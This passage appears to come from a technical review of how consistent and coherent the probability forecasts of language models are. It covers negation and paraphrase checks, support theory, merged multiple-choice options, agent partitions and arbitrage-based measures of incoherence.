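Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that general ability could produce such a correlation even if consistency itself does not make forecasts more accurate. Comparisons between forecasters also do not show that a forecaster's inconsistent answers are its wrong ones. Testing this would require comparing consistency with accuracy question by question.

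### ArbitrageForecaster

If consistency itself improved accuracy, making a forecaster more consistent should lower its Brier score. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects a model's forecast using the model's answers to related questions. The program generates the related questions, collects the answers separately, and treats the forecasts as market prices. It then finds the consistent prices that would give an arbitrage trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the new price for the original question as the corrected forecast.

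With a paraphrase, this amounts to averaging the two forecasts' log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Forecasts of 50% and 60% become about 55%. The corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent. Suppose the model gives 50% for a question, 60% for its paraphrase and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program uses the second answer to correct the first to about 55%, and the third to correct the second to about 65%. The forecasts for the original question and its paraphrase still differ by 10 points.

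Applying the program to its own output can shrink the gap. Paleka and colleagues prove that the guaranteed profit goes to zero as the rounds continue if the program generates the same related questions each time and the corrected forecasts settle at values strictly between 0 and 1. Negation suits this approach because the negation of a negation is nearly the original question. But using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and nesting them four deep would cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o mini.

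They therefore tested only a few versions, all based on GPT-4o mini. These are the results on news questions after four rounds of correction:

| Check used for correction | Negation failures | Paraphrase failures | Conditional failures | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 27% | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 98% | 0.202 |
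| Expected evidence | 53% | 18% | 87% | 0.173 |

Correction improved consistency on the checks it used, but not reliably on others. Correcting for negation more than doubled the average violation of the conditional check, from 0.062 to 0.131, and made the forecasts less accurate. Most of the loss in accuracy came in the first round, which raised the Brier score to 0.204. Accuracy may have fallen because the model forecasts negated questions less well, so mixing in those answers adds error.

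The small improvement from paraphrases could come from averaging several forecasts, which often reduces error whether or not the result is consistent. The expected-evidence version had the best accuracy, and its average violation across all ten checks fell from 0.030 to 0.017. Paleka and colleagues had predicted it would help, because it brings other relevant events into the forecast, but they did not think the evidence clearly showed greater accuracy. Other methods correct a whole set of answers at once by projecting it onto the nearest coherent set.

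These results weaken the case for training models to pass simple checks. A model rewarded for passing negation and paraphrase checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose checks that the model is likely to fail.

### Separate sessions and a shared one in 2026

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, repeated the simple checks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. They based their questions on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. Ten pairs tested negation, ten tested paraphrase, and ten series of six questions tested whether probabilities moved in the right direction as a threshold changed. The models answered the questions once in separate sessions and once in a single chat, where earlier questions and answers remained visible.

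In separate sessions, most combinations of model and rule produced violations in more than half of cases. In a single chat, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10% overall and Gemma's to one case in 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but have no common representation that persists between conversations. This fits the earlier finding that models can reconcile answers by simple arithmetic when the answers appear together.

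Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation, since a bettor can multiply the stakes on even a small one. The formula for the arbitrage profit separates the large contradictions from the small ones among the examples they publish:

| Model | Questions, asked separately | Answers | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election / someone else wins | 50%, 55% | 0.003 |
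| Gemini 2.5 Pro | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by September 2026 / does not | 35%, 88% | 0.079 |
| Gemma 4 31B | The same | 15%, 80% | 0.004 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | The same | 20%, 90% | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | An India–Pakistan conflict kills at least 1,000 people before 2027 / deaths "reach four figures" | 3%, 10% | 0.022 |

Two of the five would pass the 2024 threshold. The models also sampled their answers partly at random, and Filbry and colleagues did not use repeats to separate this noise from the effect of wording. Their rates therefore can't be compared with o1-mini's 58% and don't show whether models have improved since 2024. Still, few users would accept a contradiction like 35% and 88% for the same blockade. None of the three models is among the strongest available in late 2026.

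### The near-perfect result for GPT-5

GPT-5, a newer model, seems to be an exception. Li, He and Li (2026) note in *Beyond Calibration* that it satisfied the complement rule almost perfectly in a comparison with people. The result comes from *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), which repeated an earlier survey about the 2020 US presidential election. In each of 553 sessions, GPT-5 answered 78 questions as a survey respondent of a given age, sex, education and home state. It answered separate questions about how likely Trump and Biden each were to win each state.

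The two probabilities summed to within 0.00004 of 1 on average, compared with 0.248 for people. The model put Trump about 82 points ahead in Missouri and Biden about 39 points ahead in Michigan, so it was not simply splitting every state evenly. A control with unnamed candidates in 2028 showed no significant difference in how closely the probabilities summed to 1, so knowledge of the 2020 results doesn't explain the consistency.

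The more likely explanation is that GPT-5's earlier answers were still in its prompt. To imitate human memory, Imannezhad and colleagues kept the seven most recent questions and answers there. Each session began with the six questions about single states, three for each candidate, so the prompt for the second question of any pair always included the answer to the first. GPT-5 only had to subtract that answer from 100%.

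By the time GPT-5 was asked about two states together, most of its single-state answers had dropped out of the prompt. It gave 18.8% of these conjunctions a higher probability than at least one of their parts. That is far below the human rate of 58.5%, and conjunctions may be harder than complements in any case. The window may not explain everything, because the probabilities of the four possible results for two states also summed to almost exactly 1, and those four questions may not all have fallen within seven questions of each other. But the figure of 0.00004 comes from a model that could see its previous answer, so it doesn't conflict with the failures in separate sessions.

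### Negation with the wording held fixed

Li and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled test on Jev, TypeSafe's typed-decision model, which returns probabilities over a supplied set of options instead of free text. They compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, whose probabilities they read in two ways. The questions were about texts rather than future events, such as whether one sentence contradicts another. Every question repeated the same definitions, and the two questions in each pair differed only by the word "not", as in "Is it true that the label is neutral?" and "Is it true that the label is not neutral?" There were 480 pairs, and the researchers sent each question in a separate request.

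| Probability read from | Average gap between the total and 100% | Pairs off by more than 10 points | Pairs with both answers above or both below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 19.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, verbalized probability | 12.2 points | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 29.3 points | 66.5% | 41.7% |

The last column matters most for automatic decisions because it shows how often a program that acts on any answer above 50% would accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both. With Qwen's token probabilities, such a program would reject both in 196 of the 480 pairs. Qwen's verbalized probabilities seldom missed by more than 10 points, and did so in fewer pairs than Jev's, but the misses were large enough to make Qwen's average gap bigger.

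Li and colleagues also asked Jev every question twice. Jev's inconsistency was about five times what the variation between repeats would produce. Jev kept its advantage over Qwen when the researchers left out double negatives such as "not contradiction", so those labels didn't explain it. Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off, so the comparison may not hold for models that reason before answering.

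The size of the effect also depends on the task. Li and colleagues cite an earlier audit of Jev that found negation gaps of only 1.6 points when the model sorted texts by topic, no larger than the gaps caused by paraphrasing.

### Flawed test questions

Some apparent contradictions arise because the tester wrote a question that isn't the exact negation of the other. Suppose one question asks whether a bill will pass by the end of August, and its supposed negation asks whether the bill will fail to pass by the end of September. A forecaster who answers 40% and 45% is coherent, because the remaining 15% is the chance that the bill passes in September.

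Deadlines are easy to get wrong even in a single question. One sample question from Paleka and colleagues is whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but its resolution criteria allow a landing until December 31, 2030, so a negation written from the title would describe a different event from one written from the criteria. In another question, about a Russian Moon mission, the criteria end on January 1, 2030, but the listed resolution date is almost a year later.

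Some supposed implications fail for less obvious reasons. In an example from the verification instructions, half of the world's population living in Asia by 2050 doesn't imply that Asia will have at least 3 billion people, because the world's population could be below 6 billion. Under the instructions, the checking model should reject such pairs. But GPT-4o both wrote the related questions and checked them, so it could miss the same problem twice.

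The ForecastBench study has similar flaws, and with only ten cases per rule, each flawed case can change a violation rate by 10 points. Filbry and colleagues pair the event that Elon Musk is "removed" as Tesla's chief executive before 2027 with the event that he still holds the job on January 1, 2027. If Musk resigns, neither happens. They also treat Nvidia's share price closing below $100 as equivalent to it dipping below $100, although a price can dip during the day and recover before the close.

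In another of their paraphrase pairs, one question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots, and the other is whether courts will "strike down" those restrictions. A temporary order can block a rule without striking it down, so blocking should be at least as likely. Qwen gave 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down, which counts as a violation, though a careful reader might give the same answers. Gemini gave 30% for blocking and 35% for striking down, which is inconsistent even if the two questions differ in this way.

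The instructions to the forecaster can also be faulty. The prompt that Paleka and colleagues print for forecasters with written reasoning, including o1-mini, has an instruction to give a small probability if a "no" is unlikely. This is backwards and contradicts the rest of the prompt, which calls for a large probability when "yes" is likely. Most models probably interpreted the sentence as intended, but anyone repeating the experiment should correct it and see whether the failure rates change.

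Such flaws inflate the failure rates. They also penalize a forecaster that reads the criteria closely and reward one that ignores them, which could weaken the correlation between consistency and accuracy.

A tester could avoid many of these problems by reusing the original criteria word for word and adding a line that reverses "yes" and "no". Paleka and colleagues considered a similar format for combined questions, with the original questions listed separately, but rejected it partly because models might treat such unnatural questions differently. Testers can also check pairs of questions that have resolved. If an event and its supposed complement both resolved "yes", or both "no", the pair was faulty. A person still needs to read the pairs that resolved in opposite ways, because mismatched deadlines affect the outcomes only if the event happens between the two dates.

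## An event split into parts

A forecaster can pass every complement check and still give three candidates chances of winning that add up to more than 100%. People's judgments tend to follow this pattern, and the experiments on language models use explanations psychologists have proposed for it.

### Support theory and the pull towards equal shares

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support *s*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of *A* against an alternative *B* is

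*s*(*A*)/(*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

The main assumption is that a general description, such as "another candidate", gets no more support than a list of the possibilities it covers, because the list reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook. The list gets no more support than the total its members get when people consider them one at a time. Replacing a general description with a list is called unpacking.

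Suppose each of the three candidates has a support of 1, but "another candidate" has 1.5 instead of 2. Each candidate then gets 1/2.5, or 40%, so the three probabilities total 120%. "Another candidate" gets 1.5/2.5, or 60%, so each two-way split still sums to 100%, as the formula requires. If the question names the other two candidates and their joint support rises to 1.8, the probability that one of them wins rises to 1.8/2.8, or 64%, although the event is the same.

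A different bias, partition dependence, can appear when a question lists all the options at once. It is a pull towards equal shares among the listed options. A simple model mixes the forecaster's own probability *p* with an equal share of a list of *n* options:

(1 − *w*)*p* + *w*/*n*,

where *w* is the weight on equal shares. With *w* = 0.3, an incumbent whose probability is 62% gets 58.4% on a list with two options, 53.4% on a list with three and 49.4% on a list with five. The answers on each list still sum to 100%, so checking the total would not detect the problem. Only comparing lists would.

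### Why random errors can raise a total

Costello and Watts (2012) object in *Surprisingly Rational* that support theory assumes the result for two-way splits without explaining it. They derive both that result and the excess for finer splits from random errors in memory.

Imagine someone who estimates the chance of rain by counting remembered days. Each memory has a mark for rain or no rain, and the person misreads each mark with probability *d*, which is at most one half. If it rained on a proportion *p* of the days, the person reads a share 1 − *d* of those marks correctly and mistakes a share *d* of the dry days for rainy ones. The average estimate is therefore

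*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*d* = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*.

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. For *n* mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, the true probabilities sum to 1, so the average total is

(1 − 2*d*) + *nd* = 1 + (*n* − 2)*d*.

The total is 1 for two outcomes, 1 + *d* for three and 1 + 2*d* for four. With *d* = 0.1, an incumbent with a 62% chance of winning and two challengers with chances of 28% and 10% get estimates of 59.6%, 32.4% and 18%, which sum to 110%. The incumbent's defeat gets 40.4%, so the estimates for the incumbent's win and defeat sum to 100%.

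The same reasoning shows which combinations of answers the errors should leave unbiased. Each added probability contributes one *d* and each subtracted one removes it, so only the surplus of added terms matters. All three expressions below should equal zero:

| Expression | Surplus of added terms | Average under the noise account |
|---|---|---|
| P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A* or *B*) | 0 | 0 |
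| P(*A*) + P(*B* but not *A*) − P(*A* or *B*) | 1 | *d* |
| P(*A* but not *B*) + P(*B* but not *A*) + P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A* or *B*) | 2 | 2*d* |

In two experiments with people, Costello and Watts found averages close to zero for balanced expressions, even though the individual judgments were biased. Expressions with a surplus of one all had about the same bias. They argue that if people relied on unrelated rules of thumb, there would be no reason to expect their errors to cancel so closely.

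### The same identities in language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran one of the first systematic tests of these identities on language models. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs were about the weather in England on a random day in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The others were mostly political and economic, such as Europe growing poorer and its unemployment rising above 20%. The models gave separate probabilities for each event and for combinations such as "*A* and *B*" and "*B* but not *A*".

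All four models showed the human pattern. Balanced expressions were near zero, and the deviations grew as added terms outnumbered subtracted ones by more. The larger model in each family deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

This pattern is weak evidence about how the models form their answers. Zhu and Griffiths point out that a forecaster who always says 50% would also produce it, with deviations of 0, 0.5 and 1 for surpluses of 0, 1 and 2. The test mainly detects a bias towards 50%, which many processes could cause.

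They also asked each question five times with random sampling. Answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, so a plot of variance against the mean looks like an upside-down U. People's repeated judgments show the same pattern. This pattern is likely on any bounded scale, because answers that average 2%, for example, have little room to vary.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler. In this model, the forecaster imagines *N* cases and counts the number *x* in which the event happens, without misreading any of them. A small sample is unreliable, so the forecaster combines the count with a prior, an initial expectation about the probability. With a symmetric prior of strength *β*, the answer is

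(*x* + *β*)/(*N* + 2*β*).

If it rains in all five imagined cases and *β* = 1, which treats every probability as equally likely at the start, the answer is 6/7, or 86%, instead of 100%. The Bayesian Sampler explains this pull towards 50% as a sensible correction for having little evidence, whereas the noise account attributes it to mistakes.

The two explanations can't be told apart from averages. If the event's underlying probability is *p*, the Sampler's average answer is

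[*N*/(*N* + 2*β*)]*p* + *β*/(*N* + 2*β*),

which is the noise formula with *d* = *β*/(*N* + 2*β*). Five imagined cases and *β* = 1 give the same average totals as a misreading rate of 1/7.

Variation between repeats could separate the two accounts if the forecaster checks all *m* memories each time, as in Costello and Watts's basic model. The variance is then *d*(1 − *d*)/*m* whatever the event's probability, while in the Sampler it is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which gives the upside-down U. But if the forecaster checks a random sample of memories, noise also produces an upside-down U. Zhu and Griffiths accept that their data do not separate the two accounts, but they prefer the Sampler because other researchers have interpreted next-word prediction as an implicit form of Bayesian inference.

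### Three labels, asked about one at a time

The typed-decision model Jev provides a stricter test. TypeSafe released it in September 2026 for programs that act directly on probabilities, such as one that flags a claim when its probability passes a threshold. The company says it trained Jev by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions, but it has not published its architecture.

Li and colleagues, whose negation results appear above, used 160 items that each had three possible labels. In 100 items, a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, passages from biomedical studies supported a yes answer to a research question, a no answer or neither. The researchers asked about each label in a separate request, and every request stated that exactly one of the three applied.

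Jev's three probabilities summed to 114% on average, and to more than 100% on 159 of the 160 items. The noise formula gives 1 + *d* for three outcomes, so *d* would have to be 0.14. Any average total between 100% and 150% would fit some value of *d*, so the other questions provide the real test. Li and colleagues described the complement of each label *X* in two ways, as "not *X*" and as "either *Y* or *Z*". The table gives average deviations in percentage points, all of which would be zero for a coherent model:

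| Combination of answers | Noise, *d* = 0.14 | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X*, *Y* and *Z* separately, minus 100 | +14 | +14.1 | −28.6 |
| "*Y* or *Z*", minus the separate answers for *Y* and *Z* | −14 | −13.7 | −4.1 |
| *X* plus "*Y* or *Z*", minus 100 | 0 | +0.4 | −32.7 |
| *X* plus "not *X*", minus 100 | 0 | +5.4 | −26.4 |

For Jev, the noise account matches the first three rows. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first row was used to set *d*, and the next two both depend on the same additional number, Jev's average answer to "*Y* or *Z*". The account fails on the last row, since random misreading should affect both descriptions of the complement equally.

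Individual answers fit the noise formula even worse. With *d* = 0.14, the formula would put Jev's average answer to any question between 14% and 86%, but Jev gave many answers of 10% or less, or 90% or more. Chance does not explain these answers, because Jev's answers to identical requests differed by only 1.2 points on average. The formula describes some of Jev's averages but not how Jev arrives at an answer.

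Qwen's token probabilities rule out the account more directly. They summed to 71% on average, which would require a misreading rate of *d* = −0.29, and a rate can't be negative. The Bayesian Sampler fails for the same reason, and support theory doesn't allow totals below 100% either.

The low total also depends on how the probability is read. When Qwen wrote its probabilities as text, its answers for the three labels summed to about 103% on average. That average looks nearly coherent only because it combines totals of about 91% for the sentence pairs and about 122% for the biomedical items.

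Li and colleagues attribute Jev's totals to over-endorsement of statements about single labels. Jev gives these statements an average probability of 38.0%, although exactly one in three is true. This excess of 4.7 points enters a three-way total three times, which accounts for the 14 points, and a negation pair once, where it accounts for most of the 5.4 points. The explanation identifies where the error arises but not what causes it. It also shows, without requiring knowledge of the correct labels, that the answers are miscalibrated as well as incoherent.

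Support theory predicts that unpacking "not *X*" into "either *Y* or *Z*" does not lower its probability, but it did so by 5.0 points for Jev and 6.3 points for Qwen's token probabilities. However, every request had already named and defined all three labels, so "not *X*" left few possibilities to overlook. A better test would leave the alternatives unnamed in one version of the question.

When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about an item in one request, its answers changed no more than they did between repeats, so asking the questions together did not help. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, became almost coherent when it answered linked stock-market questions in one query. Jev's probabilities do total 100% in its multiple-choice format, but only because the format forces them to.

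### Merged options that score below one of their parts

A model's probabilities can sum to 100% on each list of options and still contradict each other across lists. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) tested this in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, using d3, a family of open decision models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. In one example, the smallest model was asked where a guitar was relative to a dog. It gave 98% to the correct option, "upper left". When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the merged option got only 31%, and the model chose "center" instead.

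Noh and colleagues merged options at random in 1,050 questions that each had three to six options. On average, the smallest model gave a merged option 11.5 points less than the total it gave the separate parts. In 31% of cases, the merged option scored at least 5 points below its most likely part, which is incoherent because a merged option must be at least as likely as each of its parts. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, had an average shortfall of 5.4 points. Lack of knowledge did not cause the problem, because merged options did about as badly on questions that the smallest model had originally answered correctly.

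Partition dependence could cause part of the shortfall. Merging two of three options reduces their combined equal share from two thirds to one half, so a model whose estimates lean toward equal shares would give the merged option too low a probability. But this bias would never make the model give "*A* or *B*" a lower probability than *A* alone, since the merged option has both a higher probability and a larger equal share. In the guitar example, any mixture of an equal share and the model's own probability would be at least 50%. The noise formula can't explain the reversal either, because its average estimate never falls when the true probability rises.

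The models seem to treat a merged option as a blend of its parts. Noh and colleagues compared several ways to predict the merged option's probability relative to the options left unmerged. Adding the parts' probabilities, as coherence requires, gave the worst predictions at every model size. For the smallest model, the geometric mean (for two parts, the square root of their product) gave the best predictions.

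Suppose three options have probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and the first two are merged. Relative to the third, their strengths are 2 and 1/3. Adding these gives 7/3, which converts to 70%. Their geometric mean is about 0.82, which converts to 45%, less than the first option had alone. A model may give the merged option too little probability because its text contains a wrong answer beside the right one, and ordinary multiple-choice training does little to teach a model to disregard the wrong half.

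Training on the correct answers raised the smallest model's accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%, but merged options still got 12.3 points too little probability. Noh and colleagues therefore developed CORE, which trains a model on several versions of each question with the options reordered, merged, removed or added.

CORE first sets a target probability for each original option, with 70% of the weight on the untrained model's own answer and 30% on the correct answer. If the model originally gives 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first option is correct, the targets are about 64%, 21.5% and 14.5%. The method leaves a little probability on wrong answers, so these differ slightly from the exact weighted averages of 65%, 21% and 14%. When a version of the question merges the first two options, its target is their sum, 85.5%. A model that matches every target is coherent on the training questions.

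The researchers measured how much probability would have to move between options for the answers to a merged question to agree with the original ones. On new questions, CORE reduced this amount from 14.8 to 5.8 points for the smallest model, while the best alternative trained on the same merged questions reduced it to 9.4. CORE also raised accuracy by 3.2 to 6.3 points across the five model sizes. For a program that acts whenever an option's probability exceeds 50%, the share of merged options that led to a different decision from the original question fell from 18.6% to 7.4%.

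The model's average highest probability stayed at about 64%, so the model did not become more coherent by becoming less sure. Coherence did not depend on the correct answers either, since consistency was slightly better when CORE's targets came only from the untrained model's answers. Accuracy improved less in that case.

Some of the improvement was specific to the training format. CORE used only the wording "X or Y" in training. It worked nearly as well for "either" and "one of", but less well for "X / Y", where 11.7 points still had to move. Noh and colleagues did not test general descriptions that don't name their parts, such as "left half". According to support theory, these are the descriptions that lead people to overlook possibilities.

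### Outcomes divided among an agent's components

An AI agent may split a task among separate models or tools and then combine their answers. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, tested what happens when each component sees only one outcome of a partition. The 100 partitions had two to four outcomes each and covered subjects such as elections, sports, prizes and economic figures. For each outcome, Kotawala randomly chose one of four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano or Llama 3.3 70B) and averaged the eight verbalized probabilities it gave.

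| Partition | Separate answers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sector of the largest US AI startup to go public in 2026 | 39%, 73%, 67%, 71% | 250% |
| Year of the next UK general election | 32%, 23%, 72%, 74% | 201% |
| Party of the next governor of Ohio | 71%, 40%, 55% | 166% |
| US unemployment rate in June 2026 | 71%, 17%, 28%, 38% | 154% |
| Confederation of the 2026 World Cup winner | 56%, 42%, 52% | 150% |
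| Conference of the 2026 NBA champion | 53%, 53% | 106% |
| Rank of 2026 among the warmest years | 27%, 11%, 50% | 88% |

Nearly nine in ten partitions had a total above 100%. The totals that Kotawala lists average about 101% for two outcomes, 129% for three and 166% for four. With *d* = 0.3, the noise formula gives similar totals of 100%, 130% and 160%. But only four partitions had two outcomes, and the groups differed in more than the number of outcomes. A misreading rate of 0.3 would also keep average answers between 30% and 70%, whereas the answers for some components were 2% or 85%. A general pull towards the middle would fit the average totals equally well.

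Some partitions may also look less exclusive when a component is given only one part. A company that trains AI models might reasonably count as an infrastructure company too, and a component that isn't given the other sectors has no information about where the boundary lies. This can't explain the total for the UK election, since the next election can happen in only one year.

Most of the excess over 100% must come from the models' own overestimates rather than from disagreement between them. If each model's answers had summed to 100%, randomly mixing answers from different models would have produced totals above and below 100% that averaged 100%.

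A separate experiment with partitions from the prediction market Polymarket shows how much each of the two sources of error contributes. Kotawala measured incoherence as the straight-line distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set. For a partition with *n* outcomes, this is usually the gap between the total and 1, divided by √*n*. The startup partition, for example, has a distance of 1.50/2, or 0.75. When Kotawala mixed the models' raw answers to the Polymarket questions, the average distance was 0.312. Adjusting each model's answers to sum to 100% before mixing reduced it to 0.098, so about two thirds of the original distance came from individual models and the rest from disagreement between them.

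Stronger models reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. The distance after the same adjustment was 0.072 for a panel of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 0.118 for the original panel on the full set of partitions. Because the adjustment had already corrected each model's own total, this comparison can't show whether stronger models overestimate less.

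Showing each component the full list of outcomes helped more than telling it that the probabilities must sum to 1. In a further test on the 100 partitions, with a slightly different panel, the average distance fell from 0.235 to 0.090 when the prompt listed all the outcomes. For three outcomes, those distances correspond to totals that miss 100% by about 41 and 16 points. Also adding the instruction about the sum lowered the distance only to 0.081, and this further drop was not statistically significant.

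The list shows a component the alternatives, but it could also trigger partition dependence. If three components each assigned one third to their own outcome, the probabilities would sum to 1 even if no component had any information about the subject. Kotawala measured coherence in this test, not accuracy, so the improvement could have come from the information about the alternatives or from partition dependence.

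Web searches made totals slightly worse. On 30 partitions, the average distance rose from 0.260 to 0.283 when the model could search separately for each outcome. The largest increase was for the world's population in mid-2027. The model found recent estimates of 8.1 to 8.2 billion in every search and gave each range a probability of about 70%, so the total rose from 125% to 222%.

In another test, on 20 partitions, Kotawala added the sum rule, the full list of components and the other components' earlier answers to the prompt for each component. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but no partition became fully coherent. Revising all the answers at once can overcorrect. For example, if three components each start at 50%, then for each one, the other two already add up to 100%. If all three answers are then lowered to zero, the total falls from 150% to 0%.

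A planning model that collected answers and submitted the final probabilities itself did much better. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, all 100 partitions were coherent, with or without a prompt that asked for coherence. This took about seven times as many calls to the components as asking once per outcome. The planner also saw all the probabilities together, so simple arithmetic would have been enough to make them coherent.

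## Guaranteed betting losses across many linked questions

Most of the checks so far test one rule at a time, such as the rule for complements or the total for a partition. A set of answers can pass several of these checks and still be inconsistent, as when a forecaster gives each of three candidates a 50% chance. Andrews and Sarkar therefore test every rule at once. They compute the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's answers to a set of linked questions.

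### The most profitable set of bets

The profit from a Dutch book is unlimited unless the stakes are limited, so Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divided the sure loss by the amount at stake. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposed such a measure for language models, then applied it in the study with Sarkar.

The calculation starts from a list of outcomes detailed enough to settle every question. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of event *i*, and let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The trader buys *b*ᵢ one-dollar contracts on event *i* at the price *p*ᵢ, or sells them if *b*ᵢ is negative. In outcome *j*, the trader's total profit is

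Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ).

The trader looks for the stakes that make the worst of these profits as large as possible, while buying and selling no more than one contract in total:

arbitrage profit = max over *b* of [min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)], with Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves exactly.

Suppose a model gives the incumbent a 62% chance of winning and, separately, a 45% chance of not winning. The trader sells half a contract on each, collects 53.5 cents and pays out 50 cents whatever happens, for a profit of 0.035 per unit staked. For any event and its complement, the profit is half the gap between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. A 10-point gap always gives 0.05, whereas the logarithmic metric of Paleka and colleagues gives a higher value when the probabilities are near 0 or 1, so figures from the two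 measures are not comparable.

### Why the profit equals the smallest correction

The arbitrage profit is also the smallest number *d* such that changing each answer by at most *d* can make the whole set coherent. In the example, lowering both answers by 3.5 points gives 58.5% and 41.5%, which sum to 100%.

For one half of the proof, suppose some coherent set of probabilities differs from the stated ones by at most *d* on every event. At the coherent prices, every bet would have an expected profit of zero. The stated prices are at most *d* better for the trader on each contract, so a trader limited to one contract in total has an expected profit of at most *d*. The guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so it is also at most *d*.

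The other half shows that the trader can always reach this limit. Imagine that an opponent first chooses a probability distribution π over the outcomes, and the trader bets afterwards. The trader's best reply is to put the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between its probability under π and its stated price. The opponent therefore chooses the π that makes the largest gap as small as possible. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, says that the trader can do equally well by betting first, which is the original problem. So

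arbitrage profit = min over π of [max over *i* of |(*M*π)ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|],

where (*M*π)ᵢ is the probability of event *i* under π. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives the same proof and credits the result to earlier work on measures of incoherence.

The calculation is easy for a few outcomes but can become impractical for large sets of questions. Four possible results per day make 256 outcomes over four days and more than a million over ten. Dragonevskiy points out that no known method checks full coherence efficiently in every case. Searching for bets on only a few events at a time is faster but can miss contradictions. A search limited to two events would miss the one between the three candidates, since any two of them can each have a 50% chance.

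### Fourteen questions about tomorrow's return

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, giving 100 stock-days. For each one, they showed the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, each divided by the standard deviation of those returns, and withheld the company's name. The next day's return *z*, on the same scale, could fall in any of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above.

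Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session and requested a probability to four decimal places. Every prompt gave the model the role of a forecaster. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

One particularly incoherent set of answers contained these three:

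| Event | Stated probability | Trader's bet | Probability after the smallest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buy ⅓ | 0.4111 |
| *z* from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buy ⅓ | 0.3944 |
| *z* from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sell ⅓ | 0.8056 |

The probabilities of the two parts sum to 0.7833, less than the 0.8167 given to the whole. The trader pays 0.2611 for the parts and receives 0.2722 for the whole. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the purchased contracts pays what the trader owes on the one sold. Otherwise, no contract pays. Either way, the trader keeps about 0.011.

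The contradiction probably came from a counting error. The numbers are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60 to four decimal places, and the prompt contained 60 past returns, so the model probably counted how many returns fell in each range and miscounted in at least one session. Correct counts would always have given coherent probabilities, because the shares of past returns in each range come from a single probability distribution.

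### Fifteen models compared

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers, 345,500 of them from GPT-OSS-120B. They chose this model for most of their experiments because early tests on other data suggested it was unusually coherent, and because OpenAI released it before the sample period, so its training data could not have included the outcomes. They asked it each question five times, computed the profit for each pass and averaged the results. The other 14 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered each question once.

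GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit, 0.0021 per unit staked (95% interval 0.0015 to 0.0027). The profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimals could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so the incoherence is real, but it is small. On an average stock-day, changing each answer by at most about 0.2 percentage points would have removed it. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average profit, 0.1994, so making its answers coherent typically required changing at least one by about 20 percentage points.

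Accuracy varied far less, with average Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Next-day returns are hard to predict, so a better forecaster can score only slightly better than the others. If returns followed a normal distribution with the standard deviation given in the prompt, a forecaster who knew only that distribution would score about 0.205 on these 14 events, near the middle of the range. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in Brier score.

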